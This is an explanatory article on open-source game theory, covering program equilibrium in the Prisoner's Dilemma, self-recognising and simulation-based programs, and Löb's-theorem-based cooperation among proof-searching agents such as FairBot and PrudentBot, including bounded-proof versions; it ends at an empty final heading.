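# Program equilibrium and Löbian cooperation in open-source game theory

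## How can programs that read each other's code make cooperation stable?

Open-source game theory studies games whose players can read each other's decision procedures. In the usual model, each player writes a computer program that receives the other programs' source code and then chooses an action for the player. Work on the model began in the 1980s. Researchers have since proposed it as a model of how AI agents, smart contracts (agreements that execute as code) and institutions with rules open to inspection might interact. Its best-known result is that two selfish players who meet only once can cooperate, with neither having an incentive to cheat, in a game where ordinary theory predicts that both will cheat.

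That game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

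| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever player 2 does, player 1 earns one more point by defecting, getting 3 instead of 2 if player 2 cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if player 2 defects. The same is true for player 2, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could switch to defecting and get 3.

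In a program game, the players choose programs instead of actions. Each program takes the other program's code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the players receive the payoffs in the table. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, whatever code they are given, but other programs can base their action on the code they read.

### A program that recognises itself

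Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the payoffs above and proposed a program that cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. The economist Preston McAfee had independently found the same program in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, which Howard discovered as the 1988 article was going to press.

To recognize a copy of itself, a program needs its own text to compare against, but it cannot store that text in full, because the stored copy would have to contain another stored copy, and so on without end. Howard solved this with an algorithm in two halves. The first half is a set of instructions, and the second half is the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's text consists of the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks, which is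 true only of an exact copy. Howard's appendix does this in 37 lines of BASIC: eighteen lines of instructions, the same eighteen lines stored as data, and an END. Programmers call a program that can reproduce its own text a "quine". Most later papers skip this trick and give each program its own code as an extra input. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the results are the same either way.

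Howard imagined a tournament in which five DefectBots and five of these self-recognising programs each play every other entrant once. Each DefectBot scores 9 points, while each self-recognising program scores 13, earning 2 points in each of its four games against copies of itself and 1 in each of its five games against DefectBots.

The general theory came in 2004 from Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium*, who started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's definition runs as follows. A list of programs (p₁, …, pₙ), one for each player, is a program equilibrium if no player i has some other program that would give i a higher expected payoff while everyone else's program stays the same. It is, in other words, a Nash equilibrium of the program game. For the Prisoner's Dilemma Tennenholtz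 gave the same program as McAfee and Howard, which later authors call CliqueBot:

```
if the opponent's code = my code: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Suppose player 2 has submitted CliqueBot. If player 1 submits it too, both comparisons succeed and each player earns 2. If player 1 submits anything else, however clever, the texts differ and player 2's program defects. Against a defector player 1 can earn 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, and a program that randomises lands somewhere in between. Switching away from CliqueBot therefore turns 2 into at most 1. The payoff of 3 is out of reach, since it would take an opponent that cooperates with a defecting program. (Two DefectBots remain an equilibrium as well, so the program game permits cooperation without forcing it.)

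### Which other outcomes can programs sustain?

The same device works far beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz's second theorem states that a set of payoffs is the outcome of some program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and gives every player at least their minimax value. A set of payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. A player's minimax value is the most that the player can secure when the others try to keep the payoff low. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the harshest thing the opponent can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect too. Game theorists call Tennenholtz's result a folk theorem, after older results about repeated games that have much the same form.

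In the proof, every player submits the same program. The program lists each player's agreed strategy and, for each possible deviator, the strategies the other players should use as punishment. When it runs for player j, it compares every other player's code with its own. If all the code matches, it plays j's agreed strategy. If player i's code differs, it plays j's part in holding i to the minimax value. A lone deviator therefore earns at most the minimax value, which is no better than the agreed payoff. Conversely, in a two-player game, no equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax value, because that player could switch to a program that ignores the opponent's code and plays the mixed strategy that guarantees it.

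The agreement can also favor one player. Suppose the common program has player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate with probability 2/3. Player 1 then earns 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 0 = 4/3, and player 2 earns 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 3 = 7/3. This too is an equilibrium, because a player who submits any other program earns at most 1. Player 2 can't lower the probability to 1/2 undetected, because the number 2/3 is part of the text that player 1's program checks. The theorem doesn't determine which of the many equilibria two players would reach.

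Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, let two players randomise over which commitment device they submit. This made correlated outcomes possible, such as a fair coin toss between two lopsided results, which players cannot produce by randomising independently over actions. Tennenholtz had allowed only programs without loops. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allowed arbitrary programs by reducing a player's payoff with every step of computation, and came arbitrarily close to such correlated payoffs for a broad class of two-player games.

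### The trouble with comparing texts

CliqueBot's obvious weakness, which Howard already saw, is that it cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own. Adding a few spaces or a comment, or translating it into another programming language, produces a new program that cooperates with its own copies and defects against the original. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan (2026), Oesterheld gave the example of two people who have the same idea but write it differently, one testing whether the programs are equal and the other whether they are different. Their programs defect against each other, and each player gets 1. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but those who write their programs at different times, for tasks much more complicated than one Prisoner's Dilemma, are unlikely to write identical ones.

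Loosening CliqueBot's comparison solves only part of the problem. Howard suggested checking just the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs that differ elsewhere could still recognise each other, but the subroutines would still have to match exactly. If a program looks only for a particular phrase, an opponent can include the phrase and defect. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words, and the winner, as far as Oesterheld remembered, contained such words and defected anyway. Biologists call this the green-beard effect. A gene might give its carriers a visible label and make them generous to others with the label, but mutants can then keep the label and lose the generosity. As Howard observed, CliqueBot's label is the gene itself. Because the whole program has to match, impostors can't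 exploit it, but a single extra space also prevents cooperation.

A pair of CliqueBots has this defect but still satisfies the definition of program equilibrium. Later authors also want "robustness", which has no accepted formal definition. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist at a conference had found this omission strange, and Oesterheld agreed that the word stands for an intuition. Roughly, a program should respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. No program can decide in general whether two programs always behave alike, but a player only needs to know what its opponent will do against it in this game. It can try to find this out by searching for a proof that the opponent cooperates or by running the opponent's code.

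### Running the opponent

A program can choose its action by simulating its opponent, with the simulator's own code as the opponent's input, and copying the result. Such a program cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, but it never halts against a copy of itself. Program A simulates program B, which simulates A, and so on without any level reaching an action.

A time limit stops the regress but does not produce cooperation. Howard considered programs that simulate the opponent for N steps, copy its action if it has finished by then, and otherwise defect. Two copies of such a program both defect, because simulating N steps takes at least N steps and so neither copy can finish within the other's limit. If the program cooperated after a time-out instead, the two copies would cooperate, but any program that idles for N steps and then defects would get 3 points against it.

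Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ended the regress with chance. The program, ε-grounded FairBot, has a single parameter, a small probability ε:

```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the opponent's program against this one
           and do what it does
```

When two copies meet, the first cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulates the second, which follows the same rule. The chance that the chain of simulations is still growing after n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average, or ten runs if ε is 0.1. It ends only when a copy cooperates immediately. The copy one level up cooperates because its simulation did, and so on back to the real program. Both players thus cooperate with probability 1, however small ε is, and each earns 2.

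This program cooperates with DefectBot only when the first branch runs, which happens with probability ε. DefectBot earns 3 in that case and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. If ε is at most 1/2, that is no more than the 2 it could have earned by cooperating.

Cheating part of the time is no better. A program that cooperates with probability p will also cooperate with probability p in the simulation, because it receives the same input in both runs and has no way to tell them apart. Its opponent therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Under the standard payoffs a player gets 2 if the opponent cooperates, plus 1 for defecting, so the cheat's expected payoff is

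2[ε + (1 − ε)p] + (1 − p) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

For ε below 1/2 this rises with p and peaks at 2, when p = 1. At ε = 1/2 it is 2 whatever p is, so even there no one gains by switching. (The bound in Oesterheld is 2/3, for a version of the game that pays 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 to a lone defector and 1 for mutual defection.)

A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but slower to run. At ε = 0.05, DefectBot earns only 1.1 against it, but when two copies play each other, each needs twenty runs on average to reach its answer. The ε-grounded program also does slightly worse than CliqueBot against DefectBot, earning 1 − ε instead of 1.

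In return, the programs no longer need identical code. The opponent can be written in another language or use another value of ε. Two such programs with different values of ε, both at most 1/2, still cooperate and are in equilibrium as long as at least one value is above zero. The method also requires only the ability to run the opponent's code, not to understand it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, count this as an advantage over proofs when the opponent is something like a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful.

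### How much can simulation sustain?

Oesterheld likens ε-grounded FairBot to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. The random branch corresponds to the opening move, and the simulation corresponds to the previous round. If simulated runs can replace earlier rounds, simulating programs might sustain the same outcomes as repeated play. Cooper and colleagues examine how many of the outcomes in Tennenholtz's folk theorem these programs can sustain.

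The 2018 design looks back only one round, and with three players its obvious extension may never halt. Each program simulates both opponents, and each of those simulations can start two more. For ε below 1/2, the probability that all the simulations finish is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 11 per cent at ε = 0.1.

They fix this by setting the depth of the simulation in advance. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one smaller than ε. That count is the program's position in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs at each earlier position, by passing them the same sequence with some numbers removed from the front, and then responds to the whole history of play. Removing those numbers lowers the count, so every simulation is shallower than the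 one that called it, and the process has to end. The number of simulations can still grow very large, but most are duplicates, so a program that stores its results has a finite expected running time.

The payoffs this approach can sustain depend on whether the programs share random numbers. If all the programs draw on one shared sequence, they can sustain every feasible set of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than the minimax value, including those that require correlated actions. If each program has only private random numbers, Cooper and colleagues prove a matching result for payoffs that don't require correlation, in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The standard Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game, because each player gets 2 if the opponent cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. So programs that only run each other can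 sustain payoffs of 2 each, as well as the uneven bargain of 4/3 and 7/3.

Outside that class, private randomness can prevent the players from sustaining an outcome they would all like. The paper's example has three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others nothing. If several defect, the two with the lowest numbers get 14 each, so defecting in return does not hurt pirate 1 or pirate 2. The only effective punishment for either of them is for each of the other two pirates to hire a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9. One lawyer alone does nothing against a defector. Suppose pirate 1's program defects only when its own simulation runs deep. Another pirate's program detects this only if its simulation runs deeper still, and with private random numbers the other two may well not both detect it. If pirate 1 defects with probability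 3/4 or more, deterrence requires each of the others to detect the defection with probability at least 3/4. But then pirate 2 could defect at those greater depths, and deterring that requires pirate 1's simulation to run even deeper with probability at least 3/4. However the depths are chosen, there is a deepest level that pirate 1's program reaches with that probability, so the requirement eventually cannot be met. Excluding programs that deliberately run for ever when they detect a defection, no set of simulating programs with private randomness sustains 10 each. Tennenholtz's text-comparing program does, because both of the other pirates always see a changed text.

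## Why do two programs that each wait for a proof of cooperation both cooperate?

A program can reason about its opponent's code instead of running it. The simplest program of this kind is FairBot, which cooperates if there is a mathematical proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's action depends on whether there is a proof that the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with these rules, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that the two programs cooperate.

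Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished 2012 draft. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reproduced the proof with Slepnev's permission and built a wider theory around it. The same six authors, listed in a different order, presented a shorter version with the same main theorems at an AAAI-14 workshop, as *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014).

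### Proofs about proofs

FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, with addition, multiplication and induction. PA's sentences are only about numbers, but a number can encode any text, including a program or a proof. So for any sentence p, there is an arithmetical sentence stating that some number encodes a PA proof of p. Logicians write this sentence as □p, or "box p". *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes □p, which can appear in a PA proof, from "PA proves p", which is a remark about PA from outside.

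Three rules, which *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) sets out, govern the box. An arrow means "if … then".

- **Rule 1.** If PA proves p, then PA proves □p. A proof is a finite object, and PA can check it.
- **Rule 2.** PA proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q). Joining a proof of p → q to a proof of p gives a proof of q.
- **Rule 3.** PA proves □p → □□p. This is rule 1 again, as a statement that PA itself can prove.

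PA has no rule for inferring p from □p. Nor does it prove □p → p for every p, even though this means only that p is true if PA proves it. The reason is Löb's theorem: **if PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p.**

If p is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □p → p means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and PrudentBot's design, described below, depends on it.

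The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence s that states, in effect, "if I am provable, then p". Logicians can construct such a sentence by much the same trick that lets a program contain its own text. Suppose that PA proves □p → p. Then PA also proves each of these lines:

1. s → (□s → p), because that is what s states.
2. □s → □(□s → p), from line 1 by rules 1 and 2.
3. □s → (□□s → □p), from line 2 by rule 2.
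4. □s → □p, from line 3, because rule 3 supplies □□s.
5. □s → p, from line 4 and the assumption □p → p.
6. s, because line 5 is exactly what s states.
7. □s, from line 6 by rule 1.
8. p, from lines 5 and 7.

### Two FairBots

FairBot's rule is short:

```
if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Taken literally, FairBot's definition does not describe a program, because a search through all possible proofs never ends if no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues treat FairBot as a formula of arithmetic, and a version that stops searching at a fixed proof length is a real program. FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects, as long as Peano arithmetic (PA) proves only true statements.

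Now suppose that two people write FairBots in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves the following:

1. □A → B and □B → A. These can be read off the two programs' code.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
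4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves both A and B, each program's condition holds, so both cooperate and each player earns 2. Two FairBots are a program equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching programs. A program that defects against FairBot earns 1, because FairBot defects too, and a program that cooperates earns at most 2.

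The proof depends on what the programs do, so they can be written differently and still cooperate. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that a FairBot written in BASIC, as Howard's CliqueBot was, would cooperate with one given as a formula, as McAfee's was.

The two programs need not use the same proof system. A FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" cooperates with one that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", because both systems contain PA, and PA is enough for the argument. But the second axiom is false, and it makes the FairBot that uses it exploitable. An opponent that cooperates if PA is inconsistent and defects otherwise will defect, but this FairBot can prove from its axiom that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates too.

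### What happened to the regress?

FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ both cooperate, although it may seem that FairBot₁ needs a proof that FairBot₂ finds a proof that FairBot₁ finds a proof, and so on. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) describes the expectation that no finite proof could contain the whole chain, so both searches would fail and both programs would defect.

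A proof can refer to another proof without reproducing it, whereas a simulation has to carry out every step of the opponent's computation. Line 4 is the statement that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, whatever it contains, then both programs cooperate. Löb's theorem turns line 4 into an actual, finite proof of mutual cooperation.

The same argument does not work for defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, LaVictoire's post announcing the preprint of the same name, attributes the difference to PA's inability to rule out a contradiction. The mirror image of line 4 would be "if PA proves that both defect, then both defect". But if PA proves that FairBot₂ defects, FairBot₁ defects only if PA does not also prove that FairBot₂ cooperates. Ruling out that case requires the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove.

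### A shorter route

A shorter argument works for programs with a slightly different rule. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) uses a lemma by James Payor: if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, reads □x → x as a statement that the group is trustworthy: if it verifies that it will cooperate, then it does. Suppose each program cooperates if and only if PA proves this statement. The programs' code then guarantees □(□x → x) → x, which is what the lemma requires. The proof takes six lines:

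1. x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x is.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by rules 1 and 2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by rule 1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

This argument needs neither the special sentence s nor rule 3, and it works for groups of any size. Critch estimates that it takes about six lines of logic, compared with eighteen for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem. Löb's theorem is still useful for showing that these programs are safe. They cooperate if they find a proof of □x → x, and by Löb's theorem, PA proves □x → x only if it also proves x.

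### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 2 where defection would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this:

```
if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
   and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Here PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PrudentBot's first check makes it unexploitable. Its second check tests whether the opponent ever withholds cooperation, which CooperateBot never does.

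That check needs PA+1 because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does defect, because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. But PA does prove that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to "PA is consistent", which PA cannot prove and PA+1 has as an axiom. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would defect against FairBot and, for the same reason, against its own copies.

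The check succeeds with PA+1, and PA can prove that it does, because PA can verify that a particular PA+1 proof exists. The only remaining condition is that PA proves the opponent cooperates, which is FairBot's rule. The five-line argument then shows that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself. If PA+1 is consistent, the check fails against CooperateBot, so PrudentBot defects.

These are the payoffs among the four programs, with the row program's first:

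| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Playing each of the four once, PrudentBot earns 8, FairBot 7, DefectBot 6 and CooperateBot 4.

### Computing outcomes without searching for proofs

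All four programs are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts, either against the agent itself or against certain simpler modal agents. A formula built from boxes and ordinary logical connectives describes each one. FairBot's is

FairBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with FairBot),

where the double arrow means "if and only if". Every mention of the opponent's behaviour has to be inside a box. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it treats two programs differently even when they always behave alike.

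PrudentBot's reference to DefectBot is essential. Suppose a modal agent's action depends only on how its opponent acts towards it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back. The agent can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot too.

The formulas make it possible to calculate the outcome of any match between modal agents. The method assigns each sentence a truth value at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. □p is true at a level exactly when p is true at every lower level. Every boxed sentence is therefore true at level 0, which has no levels below it.

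Level 0 represents the case where PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. Level 1 represents the case where PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and so on. Assuming all these systems are consistent, the actual outcome is the one the sequence settles on.

Take PrudentBot against CooperateBot, and write ⊥ for a contradiction. CooperateBot always cooperates, so PrudentBot's first check succeeds at every level. The other check asks whether PA+1 proves something false, namely that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 can do so only if it is inconsistent, which in symbols is □□⊥. PrudentBot therefore cooperates exactly where □□⊥ is true:

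- At level 0, □□⊥ is true, like every boxed sentence, so PrudentBot cooperates.
- At level 1, □□⊥ requires □⊥ to be true at level 0. It is, so PrudentBot cooperates.
- At level 2, □□⊥ requires □⊥ to be true at level 1 as well. That would require ⊥ to be true at level 0, and a contradiction is never true. PrudentBot defects.
- At every higher level the same failure recurs, so PrudentBot defects.

The same method gives these results (C for cooperate, D for defect):

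| Program and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D |

This also shows why two FairBots have only one possible outcome. The rule "I cooperate if and only if you do" would allow either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. With the box, each level's result depends only on lower levels, so cooperation at level 0 leads to cooperation at every level above it.

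Two of the authors wrote software that calculates these outcomes, and LaVictoire recalls that the group found PrudentBot only after they had this software. Duclaux and colleagues cite a 2026 library by A. M. Berns that uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to formalise modal agents with no limit on proof length. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) describes a Lean proof of Solovay's theorem, the central result about the logic behind these calculations. The theorem states that the logic's laws are exactly the general laws of provability that PA can prove.

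### Why no modal agent is best

No program can do best against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everything except X. The same problem arises among modal agents, because if two of them ever act differently against some modal agent, another modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

Barasz and colleagues' example is TrollBot, which perversely cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 2 against TrollBot because it cooperates with DefectBot, while PrudentBot defects against DefectBot and so earns 1 against TrollBot.

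WaitFairBot presents a problem without the arbitrary rewards that can make TrollBot seem contrived. For each number K, there is a version of WaitFairBot that defects at levels 0 to K. At any later level, it cooperates only if its opponent cooperated at every earlier level from K onward. Until level K, it looks exactly like DefectBot. An agent that defects against DefectBot must start defecting at some level. If K is large enough, the agent is already defecting against WaitFairBot at level K, so WaitFairBot never cooperates.

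A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+n, with n greater than K, reaches mutual cooperation with version K, but it fails against a version with a larger K. CooperateBot gets cooperation from every version, but DefectBot exploits it.

Another difficulty is JustBot, which cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Since JustBot always acts as FairBot does, modal agents cannot tell the two apart, and none can exploit it. A program that is not a modal agent can exploit JustBot by cooperating with the exact text of FairBot and defecting against everything else. Barasz and colleagues left open whether a weaker but still useful definition of "best" could work for modal agents.

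### Proof meets simulation

The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. It is not a modal agent, but Oesterheld proved in 2022 that it cooperates with the proof-based FairBot. Let F be "FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded program" and G be "the ε-grounded program cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code gives □G → F. The ε-grounded program's code gives F → G, because it either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot. Together these give □G → G, so PA proves G by Löb's theorem, and both programs cooperate.

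PA can handle the randomness if the program's random choices come from a string of bits supplied as input. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates immediately when the first three bits are all 0. The proof then needs only two cases, strings that begin with three zeros and strings that do not.

PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the ε-grounded program. That program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot cannot prove that the program defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against the ε-grounded program. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot instead requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. It cooperates with the ε-grounded program if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.9 when ε is 0.1.

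Oesterheld also included CIMCIC, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, that implication follows directly from the code, without Löb's theorem. With suitable values of ε and θ, any two of these four programs (FairBot, CIMCIC, the modified PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot) cooperate and form a program equilibrium.

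## Does the result hold when the search for proofs is limited?

A FairBot that can be run in practice has to limit its proof search. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of mutual cooperation exists, but not that it is short enough for the programs to find. Raising the limit might not help, because the proof could get longer too. FairBot(k), which considers only proofs of at most k symbols, is a different program for each k, and any proof about it has to mention k. If the shortest proof that two copies cooperate always had more than k symbols, they would defect at every limit.

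Barasz and colleagues wrote in 2014 that all their tools have bounded versions and that, with the right parameters, all their theorems would hold for real programs, but they left the construction of those programs to the reader. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, still thought it unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to establish bounded versions of every modal agent. A bounded version of FairBot was already established, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, had proved a version of Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* later published this work as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019).

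### Löb's theorem with a limit

Write □ₖp for "p has a proof of at most k symbols", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In the case that matters here, the theorem is: **if the proof system proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold above which it proves p(k) for every k.** (The general version replaces the limit k with any computable function of k that grows fast enough.)

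The proof follows the same route as the proof of Löb's theorem, but now every step has a cost in symbols:

- **Joining proofs.** A proof of p → q with a symbols and a proof of p with b symbols give a proof of q with a + b + c symbols, where c is a constant.
- **Filling in a number.** A general proof that something holds for every k yields a proof for one particular k. The extra cost is a constant plus about log k symbols, because that is how many binary digits k has. For a trillion it is 40.
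- **Checking a proof.** If a statement has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove that it does, in at most E(n) symbols. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems.

Here, a proof is "short" if it has at most (log k)² symbols. Critch leaves this cut-off general, but a specific one makes the sizes easier to follow. The next step is to construct a formula s(k) that means "if s(k) has a short proof, then p(k)". This is the self-referential sentence from Löb's proof with k added as a parameter, so that one formula covers every k.

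1. The system has a general proof that s(k) is equivalent to "if s(k) has a short proof, then p(k)". Its length does not depend on k.
2. For one particular k, filling in the number gives a proof of that equivalence whose length is at most some multiple of log k.
3. Suppose that s(k) has a short proof. Joining it to step 2 gives a proof of "if s(k) has a short proof, then p(k)", which has at most (log k)² symbols plus a multiple of log k.
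4. By checking the short proof, the system can also prove "s(k) has a short proof". This takes at most E((log k)²) symbols, which is less than √k once k is large.
5. Joining steps 3 and 4 gives a proof of p(k) with at most (log k)² + √k symbols plus a multiple of log k. For large k the total is below k, so □ₖp(k) is true. By the theorem's assumption, so is p(k).
6. Steps 3 to 5 derive p(k) from the supposition that s(k) has a short proof. But that implication is s(k) itself, so the system has now proved s(k) for every large k, in a proof of fixed length.
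7. Filling in a particular k costs a multiple of log k, which is less than (log k)² for large k. So s(k) does have a short proof, and p(k) follows.

At k = 1 trillion, log k is about 40, (log k)² is about 1,600 and √k is 1 million. Each quantity eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of the one before it, so the constants don't matter when k is large enough.

### Two copies of FairBot(k)

Let p(k) be "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so □ₖp(k) → p(k) follows directly from the code for every k. By the theorem, two copies cooperate for all sufficiently large k. The proof they need is a general proof of fixed length with k filled in. Writing k takes about log k symbols, so the proof's length grows only like log k, while the limit is k.

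Critch and colleagues, who call the program DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), asked about 100 computer science students and faculty over several talks what two such programs would do. About 95 per cent predicted that the search would run out and the programs would defect. They are right for small k, because no relevant proof fits within the limit. Critch shows that there is a threshold above which the programs cooperate but does not compute it, and Critch and colleagues list calculating the required k for any particular match as an open problem.

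The result also holds for programs that are not copies of each other. Critch calls a program with parameter k "G-fair" if it provably cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that its opponent cooperates with it. Here ℓ is the length of the opponent's code and G is an increasing function. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs A and B have a threshold r such that A with parameter m and B with parameter n cooperate with each other whenever m and n both exceed r.

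The allowance G(ℓ) is needed because m and n may be very different. A proof about an opponent with a very large n must include n, so it might not fit within a modest m. But n also appears in the opponent's code, and longer code brings a larger allowance. If proof checking scales linearly, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough, and an opponent with 1,000 characters of code adds seven million symbols to the limit.

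Fairness is a rather weak requirement, since a G-fair program may also cooperate for other reasons. It still excludes PrudentBot, which defects against CooperateBot despite having a proof that CooperateBot cooperates.

Programs can also cooperate without proof that the opponent is certain to do so. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k, two copies of this variant both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or 0.8 when q is 0.9.

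### The lenient program that defects

CUPOD(k), for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses FairBot's default:

```
if there is a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent
   defects against CUPOD(k): defect
otherwise: cooperate
```

CUPOD looks like the more cooperative of the two programs. It never defects against an opponent that cooperates, because it defects only if it finds a proof that the opponent defects, and the proof system proves only true statements. But it can be exploited when the limit on proof length is too low. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters. A limit of a billion characters is more than enough for such a proof.

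For large k, two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. Let p(k) be "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, CUPOD(k) finds it and defects, which again gives □ₖp(k) → p(k). Löb's theorem leads to whichever action a program takes on finding a proof, and the default action matters only when the search fails. The two copies of CUPOD(k) therefore get 1 each, while two copies of FairBot(k) get 2 each. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to open their rules to each other should first move from CUPOD-like policies to FairBot-like ones.

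### What the search costs

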